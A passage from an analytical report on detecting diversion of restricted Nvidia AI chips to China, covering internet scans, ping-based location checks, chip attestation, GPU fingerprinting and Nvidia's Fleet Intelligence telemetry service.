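Nvidia did not deny Lava's finding, but it has not said publicly whether it looked up any of the identifiers. Its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that diversion was "a drop in the bucket" next to China's existing domestic computing power. The spokesperson said that, with tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries, the report "again demonstrates that smuggling is a nonfactor".

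This answers a question about scale, which Lava's data can't settle, but leaves out who bought these 32 chips, which Nvidia is best placed to answer. Finding out would take little work. Lava had already reported a security flaw in DCGM Exporter to Nvidia, which published a bulletin about it on 28 July, so the two companies had a way to exchange a list of the chips. But if Nvidia traced them to a current customer, it would have to resolve that red flag before selling to the customer again.

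### Who appears in the data

Lava could find a GPU only if its operator had installed DCGM Exporter and left it open to the internet. Both depend on the operator's habits, which have little to do with whether the chip is legal. Lava's technology chief, Yakir Kadkoda, said in Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* that cloud customers "often don't know exactly what they're inheriting or exposing". Voltage Park, an American cloud provider, had the largest group of open servers and told Lava that its customers had installed DCGM Exporter on all of them. Nearly 60% of the GPUs in the global sample were idle when Lava observed them, a figure that Lava said does not represent the industry.

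Such a sample can be very lopsided. Romania had about 17% of the GPUs in Lava's first count, far more than its share of the world's AI hardware. A few careless operators there probably account for most of them. A large Chinese fleet could also be missing from the count if the few operators running it were careful.

Nvidia replied as if the 32 B300s were the only ones in China. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, Lava's 12,000 GPUs are about one in every 1,700. If B300s in China were exposed at the same rate, the 32 would represent more than 50,000. That isn't a credible estimate either, because nobody has measured the exposure rate in China, and one more administrator leaving servers open might have doubled the 32. Depending on the rate assumed, the same data can support "a nonfactor" or a large smuggling trade.

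The count is therefore neither an estimate of the number of restricted GPUs in China nor an upper bound. It is a minimum only to the extent that the addresses are right. Publicity will also make the method less useful. Lava has urged operators to close their monitoring pages, and the more that do, the fewer GPUs a later scan will find, even if the number in China is growing.

A scan of this kind cannot find GPUs that are not connected to the internet. An operator can carry drivers, training data and model weights into a building on disks and run a cluster with no outside connection, an arrangement called an air gap. An air gap slows updates and prevents remote work, so a cloud company, whose customers have to connect, could not use one. A military laboratory might want one anyway, for secrecy. Many ordinary clusters are also largely hidden, with thousands of GPUs on a private network behind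 a few gateways. Scans of the open internet will therefore tend to find small cloud firms and university laboratories and to miss the military users who worry BIS most.

### Weighing a sighting against an absence

Despite these limits, finding a B300 at a Chinese address gives the vendor good reason to ask the chip's first buyer for an explanation, and the vendor can use the identifier to find out who that buyer is. If the address is right, the sighting also refutes any claim that such chips can't be used in China.

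Besides the sighting, evidence that restricted chips have reached Chinese users includes the GB300 rack in the Shanghai loan documents and the traces that GPUs leave in a model's weights. The research group UnemploymentLabs used such traces to match six Chinese AI models to Blackwell hardware, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. It confirmed the match for two of the models on physical Blackwell chips.

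| Evidence | Which chip | Where | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava's B300s | Exact model and unique identifier | China, judging by the address | Unknown customer, reportedly on China Telecom's network |
| GB300 rack in loan documents | Serial number and model | A named site in Shanghai | Shanghai Shuoyao |
| Patterns in model weights | Generation and likely model | Unknown | The company that trained the model, as owner or renter |

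The loan documents are the strongest evidence about a single system, because they place an identified rack at a named site. The weights suggest that Chinese developers have been using Blackwell chips that a scan of Chinese addresses might never find. As UnemploymentLabs itself stresses, the weights do not show where those chips are.

A scan that finds no restricted GPUs would hardly change anyone's estimate of whether a diverted fleet exists. If a fleet has 1,000 GPUs in 125 servers, and each server has a one in 1,700 chance of being open to the internet, the chance that a scan finds none of them is about 93%. In practice it would be higher, because one team usually sets up all the servers in the same way, so either most of them are open or none are.

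A lack of warranty claims can carry more weight than a lack of network responses, because a large fleet is expected to produce some claims, but no owner is expected to leave a monitoring page open to the internet. A lack of responses would count as evidence only if owners first agreed that their GPUs would report at set times, so that a chip that stopped replying would stand out.

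## Timing a chip's replies: the ping-based location check

In the ping-based location check, a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a message and times the reply. A smuggler can fake a label, a lease or an internet address, but cannot make a signal travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum on how far the chip can be from the server.

Much of the technique comes from research on whether cloud companies were quietly moving customers' data abroad. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applied it to export controls. Satellite positioning would be far more precise, usually to within 100 metres, but Brass and Aarne advise against relying on it because the signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre and are easy to fake. Researchers at the University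 of Texas once used false GPS signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

### How the exchange works

The check has five steps, which O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe in much the same way as Brass and Aarne:

1. The landmark generates a random number that it has never used before, sends it to the chip and notes the time.
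2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it.
3. The signed number travels back, and the landmark notes when it arrives.
4. The landmark checks that the signature belongs to the chip it meant to question.
5. The landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance, which draws a circle on the map. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside every circle.

The number has to be new each time so that nobody can send a recorded reply. The signature stops the owner from using an ordinary computer in Singapore to reply in place of a GPU in Shenzhen. The landmark times the reply on its own clock, so changing the server's clock doesn't affect the measurement.

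Most GPUs cannot communicate over the internet by themselves. An unsigned, undated implementation note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, explains that the server's main processor (CPU) has to handle the connection and pass along the signed reply. The CPU must never have access to the signing key, because it could then sign replies itself while the GPU was somewhere else. The note suggests that each landmark measure the delay about 20 times and keep the shortest result, which is sound because congestion and detours can only lengthen a delay.

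### The key inside the chip

Signing the random number is a form of chip attestation, the cryptographic proof of identity that inspectors could also request from a running server. The vendor gives each chip a pair of mathematically linked keys. The chip signs with the private key, which stays inside it. The public key can check signatures but not make them, so the vendor can share it freely, along with a certificate confirming that it belongs to a genuine chip.

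Nvidia built attestation for a different purpose, to support its Confidential Computing feature, which protects a cloud customer's data from the company that runs the cloud. The customer first needs evidence that the GPU is genuine and running unaltered firmware, so the GPU signs a report on its firmware, and the checker compares the report with reference values from Nvidia. Intel offers a checking service that can pass the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's attestation service or examine it locally, but even the local option gets the reference values and the certificate's status from Nvidia.

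BIS or an outside auditor could therefore run the landmarks without Nvidia, but would still need Nvidia to confirm which keys belong to genuine chips. CENSUS, a security firm, tested attestation on H100s in Google's cloud and found that the core functions worked as expected. But outsiders cannot verify some of the firmware it relies on, so attestation still depends heavily on trusting the vendors.

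Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 and H200 support this kind of attestation. TechInformed reports that the newer Blackwell chips have stronger attestation and security controls than Hopper or the older Ampere generation, which includes the A100. Nvidia plans to offer its own location feature on Blackwell first. IAPS thinks existing Nvidia and AMD chips probably need only a firmware update to take part in location checks, though it is less sure about AMD's, which it says "likely" contain a suitable security processor.

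### From milliseconds to kilometres

If *T* is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and *v* is the speed of the signal, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *T* / 2

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km. In a vacuum, light covers about 300 km per millisecond, which allows 150 km. The IAPS report uses the one-way time, so it doesn't divide by two.

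Suppose a landmark in Singapore pings a GPU and receives a reply within 10 milliseconds. The GPU is then at most 1,000 km away if the signal travelled through fibre, and at most 1,500 km away through any medium. Excluding China's outposts on disputed reefs in the South China Sea, the nearest part of China is the island of Hainan, about 2,000 km from Singapore. The chip may be in Singapore, Malaysia or parts of Indonesia, but it isn't in a Chinese data centre.

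The same reasoning gives each landmark a deadline, the longest delay that still rules out the chip being in China. The distances below are approximate and follow the shortest path over the globe.

| Landmark | Nearest Chinese territory | Deadline at fibre speed | Deadline at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 8.3 ms | 5.5 ms |
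| Hanoi | 140 km | 1.4 ms | 0.9 ms |
| A Vietnamese town 20 km from the border | 20 km | 0.2 ms | 0.13 ms |

Singapore and Malaysia are easy cases, but northern Vietnam is very hard because a 1.4 ms deadline leaves almost no room for real network delays. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a paper on checking where websites are hosted, allows about 5 ms for delay at a network's edge. That is equivalent to 500 km, more than three times the distance from Hanoi to the border. A landmark in the same building as the GPUs, or connected to them directly by fibre, could meet the deadline, but a server reached over the ordinary internet probably could not.

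The choice between the two speeds can change the conclusion. In an example from IAPS, a GPU in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka in 4.665 ms each way. At fibre speed, the GPU must be within 933 km of Osaka, and IAPS concludes that it is implausible for the chip to be in China. The margin is thin, since the eastern tip of China's Jilin province is about 960 km from Osaka. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit becomes 1,400 km, which includes Shanghai. A landmark in Tokyo would easily rule out China.

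Fibre speed is a reasonable assumption for ordinary traffic, but part of a route could use a faster medium such as radio. Assuming the speed of light in a vacuum instead removes that doubt, but after some experiments with real delays, IAPS estimates that more than half of honest chips might then fail to show that they are in a permitted place. Internet traffic also often takes long detours. The report describes a message from Moscow to New York that could travel 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart.

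Landmarks close to the chips solve most of this. IAPS thinks several per continent would be enough for the Americas, Africa and Australia, and several more for Western Europe. In East Asia and parts of South-East Asia and Eastern Europe, each major city or subregion would need its own. It expects the total to be several dozen at most. None has to be in China, because the aim is only to confirm that chips are in permitted places.

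### Signing takes time

The delay that the landmark measures also includes the time the chip spends producing its signature. Nothing travels during that time, but the landmark cannot see the difference. If signing takes *s* milliseconds, the formula becomes

*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *s*) / 2

This is safe only if nobody can make the chip sign in less than *s*. If someone can, the circle is too small, and the check might pass a chip that is outside it. A cautious verifier that doesn't know the shortest possible signing time has to set *s* to zero and accept a larger circle.

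A reply from a GPU in southern Malaysia, near Singapore, might take 1 ms on the network and 15 ms to sign. If *s* is zero, the 16 ms total puts the GPU within 1,600 km of Singapore at fibre speed, which still rules out China. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit is 2,400 km, which includes Hainan. For a check in Hanoi, the same signing time would give a circle covering much of southern China at either speed.

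A full attestation adds far more delay, because checking an H100 through the normal software, with its downloads and certificate look-ups, can take tens of seconds. At fibre speed, ten seconds of round-trip delay corresponds to a distance of a million kilometres. A location check therefore needs a short signing routine with a predictable duration, and the landmark has to do all the other checks outside the timed exchange.

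A neater solution is "distance bounding", which Stefan Brands and David Chaum described in 1993. The chip first commits to a string of secret random bits. The landmark then sends its own random bits one at a time, and the chip immediately returns each one combined with one of its secret bits, which takes almost no time. The chip signs a record of the whole exchange only afterwards, so the slow signing step adds nothing to the measured distance. However, the chip would have to produce the rapid answers itself, and present GPUs may not have a suitable circuit for that.

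### Fast replies and slow replies

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, because the reply could not have come from far away in that time, but a slow reply is compatible with almost any location. According to IAPS, the average round trip takes about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul. At fibre speed, a 356 ms reply could come from a chip up to 35,600 km away. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the chip could be anywhere.

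A missing reply is even weaker evidence of where a GPU is. The GPU may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off, behind a firewall, on a network with no outside connection, or still in its box, as some of Megaspeed's were.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume a chip is somewhere prohibited unless its replies show otherwise. Owners would then gain nothing by deliberately slowing the replies, since a slow reply would only bring an investigation. The weakness is that many honest owners would be investigated too.

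Suppose that one in 100 exported GPUs has been diverted to China and that half of the compliant ones reply too slowly to pass, roughly the rate IAPS fears at the cautious speed. Out of 10,000 GPUs, 100 diverted and 4,950 compliant ones would fail, so only about 2% of the failures would be diversions. If closer landmarks cut the failure rate of compliant GPUs to one in 100, only 99 of them would fail, and about half of all failures would be diversions. The main benefit of paying for extra landmarks is therefore that investigators would have fewer false alarms to check.

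Repeating the check also helps. The unsigned implementation note recommends flagging a chip only after a consistent pattern of bad readings over hours or days. IAPS adds that a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time may mean that someone has moved it, although a change in the network could also cause this.

The verifier also has to know which chips should be replying, or a failure means nothing. IAPS recommends a central register of chips, like the one that random return requests would need, which could also list each chip's expected location. With a register and a duty to reply, the check would have been a serious problem for the people behind the Super Micro scheme, because servers already in China could not have answered a ping from Bangkok within 8 ms.

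### Keys, landmarks and network routes

IAPS sorts potential cheaters by how much they would spend and how much they fear being caught. An established American company would hardly risk cheating. A shell company might spend a fair amount but needs to stay hidden, and a hostile government may not care if anyone finds out. The check deters established companies well and shell companies fairly well, but a government could probably defeat it if it cared enough about a particular group of chips.

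The most serious weakness is the private key. If someone copied it out of a chip, another device could sign in that chip's place from a permitted country. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue for location checks, and say it is unclear how well the H100's key is protected. Nvidia did not design Confidential Computing to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, and a smuggler has unlimited time with it. However, each chip has its own key, so unless a whole generation of chips shares a flaw, an attacker would have to repeat the work for every GPU, which is much less attractive for 10,000 chips than for ten.

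*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure add-on for future AI chips and argues that stronger physical protection of the identity key would make location checks much more trustworthy than on existing chips. The add-on could also do the timing itself and confirm that it is in a permitted area without disclosing where.

Landmarks are ordinary servers, and an attacker who controlled one could make it report false times. Research cited by IAPS found that manipulating a third of the landmarks could move an estimated location by about 700 km. A verifier can reduce this risk by requiring consistent results from several landmarks, securing them, and keeping them out of countries whose governments might interfere. An attacker could also overload the landmarks with traffic so that compliant chips appear not to respond, but the verifier would probably notice quickly.

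Network routes are less of a danger than some accounts suggest if the verifier uses the physical limit. IAPS warns that private fibre lines, which avoid the detours and congestion of the public internet, could make a chip seem closer to a landmark than it is. This is a problem for systems that estimate distance from typical internet delays, such as the one the implementation note proposes, which uses a curve that about 95% of past measurements fall below. But a signal on a private line still travels at fibre speed. The line can shrink the circle that the formula gives, but the chip will always be inside it. Only a medium faster than fibre can break the 100 km rule, and nothing can break the 150 km rule. A verifier would do best to use the physical limit to clear chips, and typical delays only to decide which of the remaining ones to look at first.

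### Trials on real GPUs

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the check already works on H100s. They give no reply times, signing times or distances for this prototype, so their report is evidence that existing hardware can run the check, but not of how precisely it can locate a chip. They also report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location software that uses the same principle.

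*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a related test on rented cloud GPUs. It used probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, to time replies from servers. For a server with Nvidia's B200 chips, 169 probes put it within 44 km of the data centre its provider had claimed and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. In another run, the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the test ruled out only nine of the 11 decoys.

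The method needs no key from the vendor and no special access, so a customer could use it to check a cloud company's claims. The lack of a key or special access also limits it as a check on smuggling, since timing a server does not prove which GPU is inside. The study infers the GPU's identity and class from its observable characteristics, which is weaker evidence than a signature. The gap between 44 km and 3,168 km is the more useful result for export controls, because it shows how much one method's results can vary between sites.

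### Recognising a GPU by its imperfections

If the main weakness is that the key can be copied, one remedy is to identify the chip by something nobody can copy. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between GPUs, so no two are alike. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested whether software alone can detect those differences reliably enough to replace the key.

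The program makes the many small processors inside a GPU race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they reach it depends partly on the individual chip, and the program records that order as a fingerprint. A number called a seed sets which part of each processor takes part and how long it waits first. A different seed produces a different fingerprint, so the verifier can send a new seed each time to prevent old answers from being reused.

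Tee and Happel ran their program on 24 rented H200s, ten times with each of two seeds per GPU, for 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs to register the chip and tried to identify it from the other two. They matched each new fingerprint to the most similar registered one, which identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they ran the program twice and used the better match, they identified the right GPU every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

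Random guessing would have been right about 4% of the time, so the fingerprints clearly contain information about which chip produced them. But the test covered only 24 chips, and a fleet of a million would contain many more with nearly identical fingerprints. The location check is easier than identifying a chip from a whole fleet, because the verifier knows which chip should be answering and only has to decide whether the fingerprint matches it. Its reliability depends on how often a different GPU would pass, and 24 chips are too few to measure a small rate.

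Tee and Happel did not establish whether a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts, temperature changes or years of use. They also do not claim that the program is secure against an owner who tries to predict or simulate its results. They suggest developing several such programs, so that an attacker who had beaten the known ones would still risk being caught by a new one.

The biggest obstacle to using fingerprinting for the location check is its run time. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a 1% variation is 29 ms, long enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km through fibre and back. An owner who could run the program 1% faster than expected could hide the distance from Singapore to southern China. In its present form, fingerprinting could support the claim that a certain GPU exists and is switched on, but it couldn't provide the timed reply that the location check needs.

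The vendor would also have to register each GPU before selling it. Each seed can be used only once, so a weekly check over five years needs 260 of them. At eight runs per seed, registration would take about 100 minutes per GPU. The vendor would have to keep the recorded fingerprints secret, because anyone who had them could answer in the chip's place. For GPUs already sold, the vendor has no fingerprints to compare.

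### What it would cost

The published cost estimates seem to contradict each other. IAPS estimated that the whole system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald give under $1 million for developing the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, and credit both figures to the IAPS report.

The difference probably comes from the size of the network. The IAPS estimate assumes several dozen servers, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. IAPS calls these figures extremely tentative. Thirty-six servers would then cost $270,000 to $810,000 over three years, which fits the total of under $1 million. At a middling $5,000 per server per year, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year would pay for 500 to 2,500 servers.

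The unsigned implementation note cites research that located devices to within about 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States using 450. Achieving that precision worldwide could easily require hundreds of servers, but a few dozen might be enough to confirm that a GPU in Malaysia is not in China.

Staffing costs could also explain part of the gap. The IAPS figures cover data-centre fees and maintenance, but a service used to clear or accuse exporters also needs people to keep it secure, answer complaints and investigate strange readings. Ten engineers at $250,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year, excluding servers. The higher range is therefore safer for planning, even for a small network.

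Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the chip trade: it would buy about 370 GPUs at the average customs value of Megaspeed's imports. Neither estimate includes what chip owners would spend on opening their firewalls and dealing with false alarms. That could be more than the estimates themselves if many chips failed the check even though they were where their owners said they were.

### Pings compared with inspections

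In the most systematic comparison of methods, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET studied five ways of locating chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Ping-based checks are a form of geolocation, as are satellite positioning and methods based on the networks a device connects to.

Only physical inspections and pings passed all four of the researchers' tests. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating how much each of the two methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. According to Tavenner, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

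The 10 million scenarios are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from one model with different inputs. Any weakness of ping-based checks that the model left out is missing from every scenario. Still, it would be surprising if the direction of the result were wrong. A landmark network costs about the same whether it pings a chip once a year or every day. Even at the highest estimate, a network covering a million exported GPUs would cost $12.50 per GPU per year. Inspectors, by contrast, have to travel again for each visit, and they check only a sample of the chips at each site.

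Detections per dollar is also not the only measure that matters, because a failed ping produces only a lead, and someone still has to find out what happened to the chip. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the ping-based method has serious limitations and that physical inspections are a useful supplement, especially for following up. Avellar and Grunewald rate the ping-based check as highly effective and non-invasive. They would use it as a continuous first screen, but they too would follow up with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

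CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that passes all four tests. A vendor with customers all over Malaysia would probably choose pings, because a few landmarks could cover the whole country. For a single large site 20 km from the Chinese border, an inspector might well be better, since pings would need a landmark almost inside the building, and someone would have to check that the owner had not tampered with it.

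## Fleet Intelligence: Nvidia's own tracking software

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built a software feature to indicate which country a GPU was running in, and had been demonstrating it privately for some months. According to the report, carried by The Standard in Hong Kong, the feature was an optional update that customers would install themselves. It would time messages between a GPU and Nvidia's servers, which is the principle behind the ping-based check.

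Soon afterwards Nvidia announced an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for tracking power use, temperature, load and errors across a company's GPUs. It did not mention smuggling or export rules, and mentioned location only when describing compute zones, which are groups of machines at the same physical or cloud location. It also denied that its GPUs contain tracking hardware or kill switches, after Chinese regulators questioned it about backdoors.

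Nvidia first called the product GPU Health and tested it with early customers, including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. It became generally available for free as Fleet Intelligence in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026).

### From an option to a condition of supply

A smuggler can decline to install optional software, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* immediately pointed out. By November 2026 Nvidia had begun to make access to its chips depend on enrolment. Computing companies in South-East Asia now have to enrol before they can become Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partner status brings Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Enrolment remained voluntary elsewhere, and Nvidia had not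 clarified whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status. Nvidia had also reportedly removed half of the Asian companies from its list of pre-approved buyers and limited Chinese customers to at most 49% of a cloud provider's sales.

On 30 November, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that non-US neoclouds would have to use Fleet Intelligence so that BIS could audit which chips they had and where. Press accounts differ on how many companies this covers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* refers to "some overseas cloud providers", while TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* describes a requirement for non-US neoclouds in general. TechRadar adds that Nvidia disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. It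 is also unclear when the requirement takes effect and whether it covers GPUs that customers already own.

The requirement may also miss buyers that are not cloud companies. Company-1, the firm in the Super Micro indictment, allegedly ordered servers as if for its own use, so it might not have counted as a neocloud. If only neoclouds have to enrol, a front company has a reason to describe itself as something else, such as a manufacturer or a research institute. Applying the rule to every large buyer in a high-risk region would close that gap but burden many more honest customers.

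### What the agent reads

Fleet Intelligence depends on an agent, a small program that the operator installs on each server. The operator must first apply for access, and Nvidia reviews the application, according to Nvidia's *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*. Nvidia then issues a token that lets the agent connect to Nvidia's service.

The agent reads each GPU's temperature, power draw, load, memory use and errors, along with the state of the server's processor, disks and network. By default it sends this health data every minute, an inventory of the machine every hour and an attestation result once a day. It cannot change anything on the server. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so a customer can check what data it sends.

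The inventory is the part of Fleet Intelligence that matters for export controls. *Get inventory report*, a page of Nvidia's technical documentation, lists the fields each machine's record can contain, including the GPUs' model, serial numbers and unique identifiers, the server's name and internet address, the dates of enrolment and removal, and a location. Nvidia could use these to match a GPU to its sales records without waiting for a warranty claim or an open monitoring page.

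The records are much less informative about end use. High load for weeks may mean someone is training a model, but the agent does not collect the model or the data. The inventory also has no field for who rents the machine.

How much confidence the records deserve depends on the generation of chip:

| Generation | Examples | Health data and inventory | Attestation through Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
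| Ampere | A100 | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40, L40S | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, B300, GB300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Blackwell's successors | Yes | Yes |

Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs sign an attestation report, which Nvidia checks daily or on demand and marks as pass or fail. An operator therefore cannot present an ordinary computer as a B300.

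H100s and H200s can also sign such reports, but Fleet Intelligence does not use that ability. It identifies these GPUs by whatever the server's software reports. Because the agent is open source, a dishonest operator could alter it to send the serial numbers of GPUs that are no longer in the building. This gap is serious because the Shenzhen repair shops mostly handle H100s.

The operator also controls how the agent runs. Nvidia's *Configuration* describes settings that turn off the inventory or the attestation, run them less often, or send the agent's traffic through a proxy. Nvidia's *Usage* describes a command that removes a machine's credentials, after which the agent sends nothing from that machine until the operator enrols it again. These options are reasonable in a free maintenance tool, but a supplier that makes the tool compulsory has to specify which settings customers must use.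 Nvidia has not published such a specification.

### How the service places a GPU

An Nvidia official told Reuters that the timing method would locate chips about as well as other internet-based services do. This is a modest claim, because such services are unreliable below the country level.

In the finished product, the location field contains a city, region, country, latitude and longitude. Nvidia does not explain in the field's description how the service fills it in. The coordinates in its sample record have four decimal places, which corresponds to about 11 metres on the ground, but nothing suggests that the service can locate a rack that precisely.

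If the service locates a server by its internet address, a gateway in Malaysia could make GPUs in China appear to be in Malaysia. The gateway would not help if the service instead timed a signed reply from the chip. Nvidia has the main component of a timed check, because each attestation answers a fresh random number, but a full attestation is too slow to use for this. A useful check would need a separate, short exchange with servers close to the customer, and Nvidia has not disclosed whether it runs one or where its servers are.

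Since version 1.4.2, the agent's reports have also included each machine's compute zone, a place name the operator chooses when enrolling the machine. This label is useful to an honest company with data centres in several countries. As evidence of location, it is equivalent to a signed declaration, since nothing stops an operator from labelling a rack in Shenzhen "Johor".

Nvidia has published no error rate for the location field, so BIS can't judge how much weight to give a report that places a server in China, or how often a report that places one in Malaysia is wrong. Nobody appears to have published an independent test either. An auditor could run one without much difficulty by enrolling servers at known sites in several countries, routing traffic from some of them through gateways in other countries, and counting how often the report showed the true country.

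### Whether Nvidia receives the locations

Nvidia described the telemetry in 2025 as "customer managed", and Tom's Hardware reports that the company "does not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software". That wording doesn't rule out Nvidia receiving location data from some customers.

Nvidia's documentation shows that its servers do receive this data. The agent sends its readings to a portal on NGC, Nvidia's cloud platform, and Nvidia's servers compile the inventory report, including the location. According to Nvidia's *Reports*, the service can regenerate an earlier report byte for byte, which it could do only if it kept the underlying records. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default storage period of 365 days, which the customer can change.

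These accounts are compatible if Nvidia's machines store the locations for the customer but its staff do not routinely look at them. Some customers may also switch off the inventory, and Nvidia would then receive no location for their GPUs. Nvidia says it gathers "anonymous signals and other metadata" about faults for its own use, and it intends to use them to predict failures. Nvidia does not explain in its user guides which employees may look up a named customer's GPUs, or on what grounds.

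The November 2026 change was therefore mainly to who must enrol and what the data is for. Nvidia now intends the records of non-US neoclouds for use in BIS audits. The software did not need a new connection for this, and the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* list none in versions 1.1 to 1.9. The notes show that version 1.5 added inventory reports with Nvidia's digital signature, which Nvidia recommends for audits and regulatory compliance.

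A customer can download a signed report and give it to BIS, which can use Nvidia's public key to check that nobody has altered it. Nvidia could also send the records to BIS directly, and it has not said which will happen. This matters because customers can limit a report to certain compute zones, groups of machines or dates before they download it. A valid signature shows that Nvidia's service produced the file, but not that the file covers every GPU the customer owns. It also does not make the recorded locations any more accurate.

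BIS would do better to get the complete inventory directly from Nvidia. Many customers would dislike Nvidia regularly giving BIS information about them. But Nvidia already holds the records and would find it hard to claim ignorance about neoclouds that it had required to enrol for export-control purposes.

### What share of Nvidia's GPUs the service covers

On 30 November Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company reports sales in dollars and does not publish the number of GPUs it ships, so the share of its GPUs covered can only be estimated.

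The best available total for GPUs in use also comes from Nvidia. When Lava reported its scan, Nvidia's spokesperson said tens of millions were in use in approved countries. If that means 20 million, the lowest number the phrase allows, the service covers about 0.5% of them. If it means 50 million, the share is 0.2%. The total may include gaming cards and chips too old to enrol, so the service probably covers a higher share of eligible GPUs.

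As a rough check, Nvidia booked $104 billion through Singapore in 2025. At about $34,000 per GPU, the average in Megaspeed's customs records, that would be about 3 million GPUs, of which 100,000 is about 3%. This estimate could be too high or too low, because the revenue includes networking equipment and the $34,000 includes other companies' components. The revenue is also from the calendar year before most of the enrolments. Together, the two estimates put the share between 0.2% and 3%. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000 GPUs.

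The total may also overstate how many GPUs the service covers in risky places. Lambda is an American company, and Nvidia runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own DGX Cloud business. Nvidia has not disclosed how many of the 100,000 GPUs are in the United States, or whether the total includes any of its own. Judging the policy requires knowing what share of the GPUs at non-US neoclouds are enrolled, and only Nvidia is in a position to publish that figure.

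However, by November the service had been generally available for only about six months, and nobody outside South-East Asia had to enrol before then. The new requirement could raise the total quickly. The service can currently verify only a small share of the fleet, but that share would be a poor forecast for 2027.

### An operator who means to divert

Nvidia's main leverage over an unwilling operator is future supply. It can refuse partner status, stop its own deliveries and withhold approval for server builders' shipments. A neocloud that hopes to keep growing has a strong reason to comply, since preferred access to scarce GPUs far outweighs the nuisance of running the agent. The threat is much weaker against a company set up to make one large purchase and disappear. Against such a buyer, Nvidia would have to require enrolment in stages, for example by releasing the second half of an order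 only after the first half was online.

Enrolment also lets Nvidia compare the GPUs it delivered with those that are running. Suppose a neocloud receives 10,000 GPUs and 9,000 are online after three months. The other 1,000 may be still in boxes, under repair or in China, and Nvidia would have their serial numbers. Without the service, it would have to infer the gap from power supplies or warranty claims, as it could have done with Megaspeed. For this comparison, Nvidia would need server builders to share their records, because they decide which GPUs go into which customer's servers.

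Software bugs can make this comparison unreliable. Until version 1.3, Fleet Intelligence reported duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs, which might have looked like an attempt to register the same chip twice. Until version 1.4, one invisible GPU could stop the agent from sending any inventory for the whole server. Nvidia has fixed both bugs, but they show why an auditor should ask the customer to explain a mismatch before treating it as diversion.

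Once a site has enrolled, Nvidia can compare its later records with earlier ones. If an identifier moves from one server to another, or a group of machines changes its internet address, Nvidia can ask why. The service also records when each machine last made contact, and since version 1.8 its dashboard has shown the share of machines online over the past ten days. A customer can choose to have long-absent machines removed automatically, but they still appear in the inventory reports with the date of removal. This makes it difficult for an operator to hide a machine's disappearance by removing it from the list, at least until the storage period ends.

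Machines also go offline for ordinary reasons. A site with 10,000 GPUs has about 1,250 eight-GPU servers. If 1% were normally offline, that would be 12 or 13 servers, and another five shipped to China might not stand out. How long a server stays offline is more informative than how many are offline, because a server under repair usually comes back. To stop smugglers from hiding a few servers at a time among the repairs, Nvidia could ask the owner to account for every machine that had been offline for 60 days, by turning it on, showing the broken hardware or naming the buyer.

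The alarm would come too late to stop the shipment, since a server can reach China within a day of going offline, but early enough to stop the next order. The Commerce Department's check on Company-1 came months too late. If Nvidia had required Company-1 to enrol and someone had been watching, it would have been clear within weeks that the company's GPUs were not reporting.

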